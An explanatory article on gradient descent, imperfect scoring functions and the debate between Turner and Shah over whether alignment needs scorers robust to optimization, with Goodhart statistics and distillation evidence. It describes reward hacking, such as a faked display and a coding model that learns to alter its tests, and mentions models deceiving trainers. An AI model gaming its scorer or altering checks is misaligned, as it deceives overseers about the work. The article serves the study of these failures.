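# Gradient descent as an optimizer working against a fixed scoring function

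## Training, scoring functions and the dispute over robust scoring

Engineers train almost all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a model a little at a time to improve its score. The score is nearly always a stand-in for what developers want, such as a rater's click in place of a helpful assistant, or a count of passed tests in place of a working program. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have long worried that a capable optimizer will find the cases where a high score doesn't match the real aim. Some of them concluded that alignment needs a score that no clever system can exploit. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) objected that this need arises only from a mistaken way of dividing up the problem. One reply to Turner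 is that training already sets a strong optimizer against a fixed and imperfect score, so the need remains however one divides the problem.

### A training step

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its weights, of which a large language model has billions. Write θ for the whole list of them. A training step begins with a small random sample of data. The model produces outputs for the sample, and a loss function turns those outputs into one number, L(θ), which is low when the outputs are good by that function's standard. Calculus then gives the gradient, ∇L(θ), which records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program moves every weight a little the other way:

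θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The arrow means "replace the old value with the new one", and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, because each sample is random.

Suppose a model predicts θx, where θ is its only weight and starts at 1. The right answer for x = 2 is 6, and the loss is the squared error. The model outputs 2, so the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight goes from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The loss changes the weight from outside the model, which never contains a representation of the loss. Much of the later dispute depends on this fact.

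In this example, the data contain the right answer, and the gradient leads towards it. Reinforcement learning works without a right answer in the data. The model acts, for example by playing a move or writing a program, and a person, a test suite or a second model gives the action a reward, a number that training raises rather than lowers. The reward need not be differentiable, because training differentiates the probabilities that the model gave to its own actions. Policy-gradient methods, of which REINFORCE and PPO are two standard examples, make the actions the model took more or less likely according to the reward that followed. Osband's *Delightful Policy Gradient* still uses both as baselines for a newer method.

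An action the model never tries earns no reward, so training cannot directly strengthen it, however well it would have scored. The model's current habits also determine what data it trains on next. Turner gives the example of an agent that likes candy and avoids dentists. It never collects reward data at the dentist's office, so nothing that happens there can change it.

### Scoring errors and robust scoring

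A scoring function (or scorer, or grader) is any procedure that turns a model's output or plan into a number. Losses, rewards, test suites and human raters all do this. A scoring error is an input that the scorer rates higher than its designers would want.

Turner describes an AI that runs mazes that each end at a gold coin. The experimenter watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the AI seems to have reached the coin by honestly solving the maze. Suppose the AI could replace the glass with a convincing display that showed it touching the gold coin while it actually touched a silver one. The experimenter would press the button. The display is an input that would be scored wrongly, and this scoring error exists whether or not any AI finds it. If a model found it and collected the reward, practitioners would call this reward hacking, which means getting a high training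 or test score by means the designers did not intend.

Robust scoring is scoring that stays correct even on inputs chosen to fool it. This is a much stricter requirement than ordinary accuracy, because an experimenter might correctly judge every run a beginner will ever produce and still be fooled by a display chosen to fool them.

### Outer and inner alignment

Turner attacks the division between outer and inner alignment, which comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper is about trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search among options for those that do well by some objective of their own. It calls such a model a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the loss the model was trained on, and the mesa-objective may differ from it. In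 a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on alignment research, Evan Hubinger called this one of the main distinctions the paper tries to draw. In the paper's sense, outer alignment is a match between the loss and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is a match between the mesa-objective and the loss.

A year later, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) gave stricter definitions. An objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. Perfect training means that the model has the best possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. A model is intent aligned, roughly, if pursuing its apparent aims without mistakes would lead to nothing that people judge bad or dangerous. Training a model to maximize paperclips is an outer alignment failure, since no amount of data makes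 that objective good. A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if the best policy for its own objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. One that deceives its trainers is an inner alignment failure.

The outer test demands robust scoring because it applies to all models that perform optimally. Suppose that in the maze the false display earns at least as much reward as an honest run. Then some optimal models put up the display, and the reward fails the test no matter how well it ranks ordinary runs. To pass, a score must have no errors among the highest-scoring behaviors, which are the ones a strong optimizer finds.

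### Turner's critique

Turner criticizes a plan built on this division. In another interview for the same podcast, which Turner quotes, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he mostly used the two terms for a two-step strategy: develop an objective that captures what humans want well enough, then build a system that has internalized that objective and does no other optimization. Christiano later explained, in comments on a draft of Turner's essay, that the score need not be exact. It might only have to match human judgement in the situations the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two differ. Turner does not present the plan as Christiano's favourite, but he thinks most alignment proposals contain much of it.

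His example is an AI for making diamonds. Such an AI has to compare plans, so its designers supply a grader, for instance the number of diamonds that an extremely smart person would expect from a plan. They then train the AI until it cares only about the grader's output. Turner says an agent "cares" about the factors that influence its decisions, and in that sense the finished AI does not care about diamonds at all. Nobody will notice as long as producing diamonds is the only way it can think of to get the top grade. But if some plan would confuse or persuade the smart person into giving an enormous number, the AI will prefer that plan, even if it produces no diamonds. Improving the AI's planning makes it better at finding such plans, so the better the second step of the strategy works, the more robust the grader from the first step has to be. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this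 kind will give some inputs undeservedly high scores, because the space of plans is exponentially large, the agent searching it is superintelligent and real tasks are hard to specify precisely.

Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose a grader estimates the value of ten equally good plans, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 1.5 on average. With a thousand plans, the figure is about 3.2. This is the optimizer's curse. Choosing the top-rated option partly selects for error, and does so more strongly as the number of options grows. Turner accepts that the curse comes in degrees. A researcher who chooses among three projects while in a bad mood may choose poorly, but the mistake probably won't be fatal. An agent that searches all possible plans for the highest grade is subject to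 the curse's full effect.

Turner adds that nobody has found a robust score even for modest goals, such as duplicating one strawberry and doing nothing else. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, simple goals should have been easier. He takes these failures as a sign that the grading set-up adds a large difficulty of its own, however simple the goal. The evidence fits that reading, but it also fits the view that any goal in the physical world is hard to write down. Turner grants that at first sight the failures suggest alignment is hard.

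Some readers objected that all planners, including people, grade their options somehow. In December 2022 Turner clarified that a "grader-optimizer" is an agent for which the grader's output is the main or only quantity it optimizes, not just any optimizer that includes a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun has used a grader, but is not a grader-optimizer. Someone whose only goal in life is to carry out the plan they would rate as the most fun is one. This second person would gladly take a plan that tricked them into expecting fun that never arrives, which the first person has a reason to reject.

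A values-executor acts on values it has learned, such as making diamonds, rather than aiming for a grader's approval of its plans. It may still misjudge a plan, and a hostile party may still trick it. But it has no motive to seek out its own errors and some motive to avoid them, since a plan that only appears to produce diamonds would not produce any. Turner claims only that its designers would not need a grader able to withstand every plan a superintelligence could devise. He does not claim that the agent would be safe, and a values-executor with bad values could still kill people.

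### Loss as a chisel

To explain how a values-executor could arise without anyone writing its values down as a score and making it pursue that score, Turner starts from the mechanics of training. A loss or a reward only changes the weights. He compares it to a chisel, which shapes a statue but does not have to look like one. Similarly, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws. The trainer is interested in lifted paws only as a step towards standing.

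On this view, a score that would be terrible to maximize might still be useful for training. Turner's example is rewarding an AI whenever it makes a person smile. Making people smile would be a hopeless objective for a superintelligence, but the result of training with that reward depends on what it builds up inside the network, which might be some real concern for people. Turner cites human beings as evidence that values can form in this way. On his account, past rewards shaped the loyalty that moves a soldier to throw himself on a grenade, but the soldier is not maximizing the output of his brain's reward circuitry.

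All this shows at most that the outcome is open. Turner has no method for predicting which values a given sequence of rewards will produce, and he calls that prediction the bottleneck problem in alignment. A later reviewer of the essay accepted the chisel comparison but argued, contrary to Turner, that it makes alignment harder. If the score does not fix the finished system's goal, the reviewer reasoned, designers have less control over that goal than they thought.

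Hubinger has partly conceded the point. Turner quotes him as saying that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to presume that building an aligned model means finding an aligned loss and then a model that optimizes it. Privately, he offered Turner a looser definition, in which the aim is a model that itself wants what the reward describes, such as gold coins. Under this definition, the false display in the maze is not a flaw in the plan, because nobody is trying to build an AI that aims at the reward. Turner wrote up this position as a dialogue, which Hubinger endorsed as a reasonable picture of his view. In the dialogue, designers can technically ignore inputs that fool the scorer, but in practice they should worry about them, because they will probably need more reward data to rule out an AI that likes silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception during training.

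The reservation concerns training, which Turner set aside. His case against grader-optimizers is about what a finished agent aims at, and he explicitly excludes the use of a grader to train one. But training also optimizes a score, by strengthening whatever scored well among the things the model tried. If the model stumbles on behavior that the scorer wrongly rates highly, training strengthens that too. A grader-optimizer searches for such errors deliberately, using its own model of the scorer to work out which inputs will score highly. Turner's critique leaves open whether it has removed the robustness problem or only moved it from the agent's plans to the training that produces the agent. The answer depends on how far selection in training differs from deliberate search.

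## The argument that training already sets an optimizer against a scorer

The reply to Turner starts with training and has five premises:

1. Training changes a model in whatever direction improves a score.
2. The pressure is strong.
3. Designers fix the score in advance, and it is wrong somewhere that training reaches.
4. Selection on a flawed score favors behavior that profits from the flaws.
5. None of this depends on the division between inner and outer alignment.

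The conclusion is that machine learning itself creates the need for robust scoring.

The first premise nearly restates the update rule, except that each step is meant to improve the score on the data sampled for that step and, in reinforcement learning, on actions the model actually took. The second premise is plausible because the same pressure produces the abilities developers want. A process too weak to find odd ways of scoring well would often miss the good ones too.

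The third premise is that designers leave the scorer alone once training begins, which is only roughly true, and that training encounters some of the scorer's errors, which is a stronger claim than that such errors exist. In Turner's maze, the false display of a gold coin is a scoring error from the start, but it affects training only if some training run produces it.

The fifth premise seems correct, because the other four don't involve a goal inside the model. They also apply to a spam filter. If the people who label its training emails mistake one company's newsletters for spam, training makes the filter block those newsletters, whether or not it has an objective of its own.

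### The pseudocode comparison

Turner's account of values-executors included pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for an AI that values diamonds. The program starts with a plan to do nothing. The AI's world model predicts the plan's consequences, and a component that responds to diamonds rates the prediction. A generative model then suggests five changes to the plan, and the program adopts the first one that raises the rating. The program repeats this process until it finds no further improvement, then carries out the plan.

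Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was surprised by this outline because it looked to him like a grader-optimizer. The loop's only apparent purpose is to find changes that make the diamond component output a higher number, and he asked why that didn't count as optimizing a grader's output.

Turner responded by applying Shah's reasoning to gradient descent. The backward pass works back from the loss through the network to find the gradient, and its only apparent point is to produce weight changes that lower the loss. By Shah's reasoning, then, gradient descent would have low loss as its main motivation, a conclusion Turner meant to cast doubt on the reasoning. He agreed that gradient descent reduces the loss locally, but claimed that this is very different from picking at random among the weights with the lowest loss of all, just as improving a plan step by step is very different from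 picking a plan with the highest possible grade. He added that it was silly to credit gradient descent with a motivation, but not an agent.

Shah accepted the comparison. Leaving aside the word "motivation", he thought it was right to describe the backward pass as optimizing the loss. He also thought that finding the lowest possible loss was a decent first approximation to what gradient descent does. Turner denied this second claim.

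The exchange supports the claim that if the planner optimizes its grader, then the backward pass optimizes the loss. Someone who agrees with Shah about the planner can therefore accept that conclusion, which is the reply's first premise. But someone who is sure that gradient descent does not search for scoring errors could instead conclude that Turner's planner doesn't either. Both loops use a score to choose their next small step, but neither, as written, includes any reasoning about how to fool the scorer, which is the feature that made grader-optimizers alarming.

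Turner had trouble making that feature into a definition. In his best attempt, a grader-optimizer plans around what the grader would output, while a values-executor uses its grader only to bid a plan up or down. To make his planner a grader-optimizer, he would replace the diamond component with one that responds to the predicted output of a diamond grader. He expected the suggested plans to change too, because past rewards would have tuned such an agent to think of ideas like studying the grader's code. Shah replied that both versions choose plans by the output of some predictive model and that the planner optimizes equally hard in both. He thought any difference in safety must come from how badly the grader fails to detect attempts to trick it.

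### Selection pressure in general

Shah also makes a broader argument that does not rely on the pseudocode. People want AI systems to do useful things for them, and that requires very strongly selected plans, however the system thinks. In nearly all the alignment proposals he considers promising, people supply information about what is good, which influences what the plans are selected for. If that influence goes slightly wrong, strong selection pushes toward something slightly different from what people wanted, and the outcomes are bad. The failure takes the form of a tricked grader in a grader-optimizer and wrong values in a values-executor.

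Turner had illustrated his distinction with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about hard work itself, and Turner recommended the second. Shah asked how she would do that, since she might instead end up with a son who values doing difficult things, enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

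He made the same point about diamonds. If the trainers once mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for producing them, they strengthen a tendency to produce pictures. Or suppose they correctly reward the AI for a plan that does lead to diamonds, but it is thinking about making pretty, transparent rocks. It may later fill the universe with clear quartz. Only the first case involves a scoring error. Better scoring on the same data would not have prevented the second, because the reward was correct for the behavior but did not determine the AI's reason for it.

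Turner found this style of argument vague and thought it proved too much. He wanted an account of what each update does to the network. He also pointed out that imperfect values need not be disastrous, because a person who loses one small habit connected with candy still likes candy. Shah said he had never claimed values must be perfect. He was worried about an agent that puts all its ability into producing pictures of diamonds, not one whose concern for diamonds has a small piece missing.

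Another participant in the discussion objected that Turner had set training aside and was asking only how the finished agent should think. Shah agreed, but answered that training and the agent's thinking both matter, and that any comparison of the two designs has to include how hard each is to produce. Shah's point is a fair criticism of any claim that values-executors are easier to build overall, but it does not show that a scorer used in training has to meet the same standard as one that a finished agent tries to maximize.

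Shah gives no measure of how far off selection can be before its results turn bad. In simple cases, statistics provides one.

### How much true value survives selection

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate answers and the training program keeps the one with the highest score. Each score U is the sum of the candidate's true value V and a scoring error X:

U = V + X

Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score V + X then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. As in the optimizer's curse, the best of 1,000 draws averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

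True value and error vary equally in this example, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

The winner's expected true value is thus about 2.3, and its expected error is also about 2.3.

The fourth premise holds here. A typical candidate has an error of zero and the winner is overrated by 2.3, although the procedure did not search for errors. The selection still achieved roughly 70 percent of the possible gain, since selecting with a perfect scorer would have yielded a candidate worth about 3.24 on average. With a million candidates, the expected score rises to about 6.9 and the expected true value to about 3.4, so stronger selection increases both the winner's error and its true value.

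The same amount of selection yields less true value when the scorer is noisier. The share of the score that reflects true value is the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and the error. If V has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 3, that share is one tenth. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates then scores about 10 but has a true value of about 1.

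These results depend heavily on the error being independent of true value. Suppose instead that effort to raise the score lowers quality, so that error and true value have a correlation of −0.5. With the noisier scorer, the top score among 1,000 candidates is then about 8.6, but the candidate with that score has an expected true value of about −0.6, which is worse than that of a candidate picked at random.

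### Heavy-tailed errors

Even independent errors can eliminate the gain if very large ones are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed because this chance shrinks much faster.

If the true values are the same as in the first example, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 56 and an expected true value of less than 0.1. With a million candidates, the average score rises to about 1,800 and the expected true value falls almost to zero, so past a certain point, stronger selection gives worse answers.

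The difference comes from the most likely way of reaching a high score. When both parts are normally distributed, a true value of 2.3 with an error of 2.3 is about 200 times as likely as a true value of 4.6 with no error, or an error of 4.6 with a true value of zero. High scores therefore tend to have some of each. In the heavy-tailed case, one candidate in 1,600 has an error above 40, while a true value of even 10 practically never occurs. A very high score almost always comes from a very large error, and candidates with very large errors are no better or worse than average.

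Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They consider all candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t, and let t rise without limit. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then the expected true value falls back to what it was without selection:

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error's tail is light enough, and true value is independent of the error and has no upper limit, expected true value instead grows without limit. The tail of an error X is light enough if the ratio of Pr(X > t + 1) to Pr(X > t) approaches zero as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet this condition, but exponentially distributed errors do not. If the error is exponential and true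 value is normal, selecting on the score raises expected true value only up to a finite level.

The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this method a reward model learns from human judgements to score a language model's answers, and training raises that score. Developers know that the reward model makes mistakes, so they also penalize the language model for drifting away from the base model, the version it started from. They measure drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as they come apart. Training then tries to maximize

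E[U(π)] − β·D_KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model and β sets the weight of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model's errors stay small near the base model.

With heavy-tailed errors, this protection can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any average reward, some model achieves it while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. If true value is light-tailed, such a model's outputs may be worth no more than the base model's. In the example above, an error larger than a million has a probability of one in a trillion. A model that produces such an output once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.00016, compared with about 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers.

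The proof shows that such models exist, but training may never find them. Under an ordinary penalty, the paper considers it more likely that reward and drift both grow, which leaves room for true value to grow as well. It is more pessimistic about cases where developers hold the KL divergence at a set level. More extreme exploits use up some of the allowed drift, so the model has to save some elsewhere, by exploiting less often or by answering less well. Once the reward is large, the paper argues, answering less well gives up less of it. This argument rests on a toy model with three adjustable quantities, not on observations of real training.

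The researchers tested two real reward models for heavy tails: a small one with 1.4 billion weights and Starling 7B-alpha, which has about 7 billion. The small model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (word fragments) were roughly normally distributed. So were Starling's scores for 16,000 strings from a chat model, although its scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was extremely improbable under the chat model and earned only a modest reward. Using it one time in a hundred would have raised average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

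These results are limited evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two reward models. The researchers measured scores, not errors, and a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error. Both models are small by current standards. The theorems that show good outcomes also assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. They also stress that heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world, so future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed.

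### A weak and a strong version

The conclusion that training creates a robustness problem has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, training reinforces scoring errors that occur on the sampled data. In the strong version, the scorer must withstand worst-case search.

The five premises yield the weak version. Suppose a coding model's honest attempts pass their tests half the time, while one attempt in 1,000 alters the tests and always passes. Developers keep the passing attempts, train the model until it imitates them, and repeat. The odds of altering the tests double each round, so after ten rounds about half of all attempts alter them, even though no step in the process involves searching for a flaw in the tests. The odds grow more slowly if the honest attempts improve, and stop growing if they always pass. If no attempt ever alters the tests, training on passing attempts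 can't reinforce that behavior, however easy the tests would have been to alter.

That last case shows the difference between the two versions. The third premise is that the score is wrong somewhere training reaches, while the strong version is about every place where the score could be wrong. The premise doesn't establish the strong version even when training pressure is strong, because a training run can heavily optimize the behavior it samples and never sample the worst input.

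Even the weak version can be serious. When a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, picking the best of many ordinary samples loses nearly all the benefit of selection, without any adversary. A scorer can also rate a model's ordinary outputs accurately and still give an enormous score to some strange input that only a deliberate search would find. That single worst input may not matter, so a developer deciding whether a scorer is good enough for training needs to know how large its errors are on the behavior the model is likely to produce, and how those errors vary with true value.

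Turner can accept the weak version. In discussion with a reader who thought his diamond-making AI would still need robust rewards, he insisted that the rewards that matter are those given to situations that actually occur. He allowed, for the sake of argument, that trainers might have to reward every such situation involving diamonds very carefully until the AI was smart enough to steer its own training. He regarded this as extremely different from a guarantee that covers every possible input. The reader worried that training keeps producing new situations, such as one in which the AI has hidden a diamond from the evaluation system. An AI that moves diamonds around could easily run into such situations without an adversary constructing them.

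The fifth premise is also secure only for the weak version. The strong requirement came from the definition of outer alignment and the plan to build a grader-optimizer. Someone who gives up both needs another premise to justify the requirement. One candidate is that the trained model learns to look for scoring errors. Another is that gradient descent comes close to finding the lowest possible loss, even if that loss depends on the scorer's worst mistakes. Shah's first approximation would supply this second premise if it is accurate enough.

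## Whether gradient descent minimizes the loss

The reply to Turner starts from the premise that training changes a model in whatever direction improves its score. The weakest version of this claim is that each step lowers the loss a little. A stronger version is that training ends near the lowest loss that any setting of the network's weights would give. An even stronger version is that training behaves like a random draw from all the weight settings with the lowest loss. Turner accepts only the claim about single steps, whereas Shah considers the random draw a decent first approximation.

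The disagreement matters if only a model that exploits a mistake in the scorer can reach the lowest possible loss. A process that reliably found the lowest loss would then reliably produce such a model, while a process that only improved step by step might settle on a model that doesn't exploit the mistake.

### Small steps and low points

If the learning rate is small enough, calculus guarantees the claim about single steps. A step changes the loss by approximately

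L(θ − η∇L(θ)) − L(θ) ≈ −η‖∇L(θ)‖²

where ‖∇L(θ)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. The right-hand side is negative unless the gradient is zero. Large steps can overshoot. In the earlier example of a model that predicts θx, a learning rate of 0.3 instead of 0.05 would send the weight from 1 to 5.8 and raise the loss from 16 to about 31. A step that lowers the loss on one random sample can also raise it on the rest of the data.

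Steady improvement doesn't have to end at the lowest point. Take a network with one weight and the loss

L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + 0.1(θ + 1)²

The loss is zero at θ = −1, its lowest point, but it has a second valley near θ = 0.95, where the loss is about 0.39. Gradient descent with small steps from θ = 2 stops in this second valley, because every small move from there raises the loss. It reaches the lowest point only if it starts below about θ = 0.05.

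Shah had conceded that anyone could construct a loss whose one global minimum sits in a deep, narrow valley surrounded by very high loss, and whose other minima are qualitatively different from it. Turner answered that the problem also arises in practice. He said SGD does not reliably find the lowest loss a network can express, and gave knowledge distillation as a major example.

### The distillation argument

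In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger trained network (the teacher). For a language model, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, whereas ordinary training shows only which token came next in the text.

Turner took the argument from Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. If direct training found the best weights for a small network, training it to imitate a teacher network could not find better ones. So if a distilled student reaches a lower training loss than an identical network trained directly, direct training must have missed the minimum.

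Pope pointed to an appendix of *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's language model Gopher. The researchers trained student models of two sizes, both directly and by distillation, and measured their perplexity on C4, a public collection of web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Student | Trained directly | Distilled | Its teacher |
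|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion weights | 29.5 | 28.6 | 21.7 (7.1 billion weights) |
| 785 million weights | 34.8 | 32.2 | 29.5 (1.4 billion weights) |

The paper's text reports that perplexity improved by more than 5 percent in both cases, but its figures show about 3 percent for the larger student and 7 percent for the smaller one. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by only about 1 and 2 percent. Direct training seems to have missed a small reduction in loss that was achievable.

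These figures don't quite establish Pope's conclusion, because they come from evaluation text and his argument is about training loss. A teacher has already learned from a great deal of text, so its probabilities may be a less noisy guide than single observed tokens. A student could therefore predict new text better than a directly trained model without having a lower loss on its training data. Direct training would then have done worse because it lacked information, not because it failed to find a low loss. The students were also tested on a different mix of text from the one they trained on.

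Another experiment in the same appendix avoids the complication of a teacher. The researchers enlarged a trained network of 417 million weights to more than three times its size, mostly by copying parts of it, and then continued ordinary training. It performed better than a network of the same size trained from scratch, even after training to what the researchers considered convergence. When they enlarged a network from 3 billion to 7.1 billion weights, it ended slightly worse than one trained from scratch. In each comparison, two networks of the same size finished ordinary training with different performance, which suggests that at least one of them had not reached the lowest loss and that the starting point affects where training ends.

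More data may remove the advantage of distillation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. When data were limited, students did better with a good teacher. Direct training always caught up given enough data or computing power, though larger students needed more. When the researchers also counted the computing power used to train a teacher for a single student, direct training gave a lower loss at every total they considered. They thought this unsurprising, since otherwise an indirect method would beat direct optimization of the same quantity for the same total effort.

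Their formula for direct training shows where the shortfall comes from:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs. The term B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. It shrinks towards zero as D grows, but it is positive for any realistic D, so the network's final loss is higher than it would be with more text.

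Turner is therefore right that ordinary training stops short of the minimum. But much of the shortfall that distillation reveals seems to come from unfinished training more than from gradient descent getting stuck in a valley. Busbridge and colleagues fitted the formula to trained networks, so we can't use it to tell whether the loss would be lower still at weight settings that neither direct training nor distillation ever finds.

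We can learn little about scoring errors from this, because the loss in these experiments compares predictions with real text, and there is no rater or test suite for the student to fool. A model that falls short of the best score is also not necessarily honest. After ten rounds of training, the coding model in the earlier example altered the tests in half of its attempts, but its average pass rate was only 75 percent because half of its honest attempts failed. Another model might fall short of 100 percent because it never discovered that it could alter the tests.

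### Random draws from networks that fit the data

Training a language model can't literally be a random draw from the weight settings with the lowest loss if training stops before reaching that loss. Small classifiers are better for testing this idea. A network with many more weights than training examples can often label every example correctly with any of a vast number of weight settings. These settings label other inputs differently, so researchers can check whether gradient descent favors some of them over others.

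In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this comparison for a network that separates even from odd handwritten digits. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, each time starting from new random weights and stopping once it labeled every image correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labeled 100 other images. They also estimated how often each labeling would occur among networks with randomly drawn weights that fit the training data. Drawing such networks would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

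There are about 10³⁰ ways to assign two labels to 100 images, but the same few tens of labelings made up 90 percent of the outcomes under both SGD and random drawing. For these common labelings, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on the further images was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the random draws. Agreement was similar for other optimizers, other kinds of network, and other tasks such as classifying film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that random drawing predicts the results of SGD to first order, while choices such as the optimizer and the batch size make second-order differences.

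This is close to what Shah claimed, although every task had only two labels and the test sets contained 50 or 100 items. The method also detects only common outcomes. A million runs will almost certainly miss a labeling that SGD produces once in a billion, and the researchers could only conjecture that the agreement extends to very inaccurate labelings. Agreement on these labelings matters most to someone worried about rare and dangerous behavior.

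Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, describe a related dispute over how well networks with randomly drawn weights perform on new data. Chiang and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used a method called Guess and Check, which draws random weights repeatedly until some fit the training data. On this account, they found that the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, and that wider networks did better. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), pointed to confounding factors in that comparison. In their own experiments, as Alexander and colleagues summarize them, Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and extra width helped gradient descent but not the random draws.

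Alexander and colleagues then studied a problem simple enough for proofs. The network is a product of weight matrices, trained to reconstruct a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. In their experiments, the table had five rows and five columns, every row was a multiple of a single row, and the network trained on 15 measurements. Many tables fit those measurements, but few have this simple structure.

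For linear networks and some nonlinear ones, random draws provably get worse as the network gets wider. In the limit, a random network that fits the measurements predicts the rest of the table no better than one drawn without looking at the data. This is because the table entries produced by a very wide random network behave like independent random numbers, so getting some measurements right gives no information about the others. The choice of training method provably matters in a two-layer linear version of the task, where an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent does well if it starts from very small weights and the measurements are suitable.

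Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row, and the right answer has the same structure. For linear networks with suitably scaled weights, Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of a bad random draw shrinks in proportion to 1/d as the depth d grows.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result about ordinary nonlinear networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They consider a uniformly random draw from all the weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples in a network of width W and depth D. Nobody could feasibly carry out this procedure, but it has no preference for simple solutions, so whatever success it has must come from the network's architecture. Suppose a smaller network of width w and depth d would give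 the right answers. Then the large random network's chance of error on a new input is, with high probability and apart from constants and logarithms, at most

wdWD/n

A large network can contain a small one in an enormous number of ways, so large networks that are nearly equivalent to the small one take up much more of the parameter space than networks that fit the data but fail on other inputs. For a small network of width w = 10 and depth d = 3 and a large one of width W = 1,000 and depth D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights.

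The bound also allows for some wrong labels. If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the training labels, a network that fits the data has to reproduce every corrupted label. With enough data, its error rate on new inputs is still at most about Wε, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A network can thus fit a flawed score perfectly and still be right on most new inputs. The guarantee is weak, however, because at a width of 1,000 it is informative only if fewer than roughly one label in 1,000 is wrong.

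The bound grows with width, so it is consistent with the proof that random draws fail in very wide networks when the amount of data stays fixed. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent picks the same networks as a random draw. Two procedures can have similar error rates but make quite different errors, and only Mingard and colleagues compared the predictions themselves.

### Whether the details change the safety conclusion

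Turner reports in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that Shah compares the view that training optimizes a network for low loss to "Newtonian mechanics", and the view of loss as a chisel to "quantum mechanics". The chisel view, which follows the sequence of gradients and what each one does to the network, describes learning more faithfully but is harder to reason with.

Shah's comparison defends the simpler view as a tool, since an engineer can design a bridge with Newtonian mechanics and ignore quantum effects, but it also implies that the tool has limits. Turner complains that many alignment researchers don't treat the simpler view as a shortcut, and react to the chisel description as if it were an interesting theory peculiar to him and his collaborators. Shah told Turner he would answer those researchers by saying that their abstraction is leaky and that they should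 be sharply aware of it.

After Turner brought up distillation, Shah said he didn't really disagree with any of it but didn't see why it mattered. He thought Turner kept listing details that an abstract argument had left out, without showing how they changed the overall picture. If Turner thought one kind of agent was safer because different rewards had shaped it, Shah argued, he needed to explain how those rewards would come about.

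Shah's challenge succeeds against the weak version of the robustness problem, because local improvement is enough to reinforce scoring errors in the sampled data. The coding model would have learned to alter its tests whether or not training reached the best possible score.

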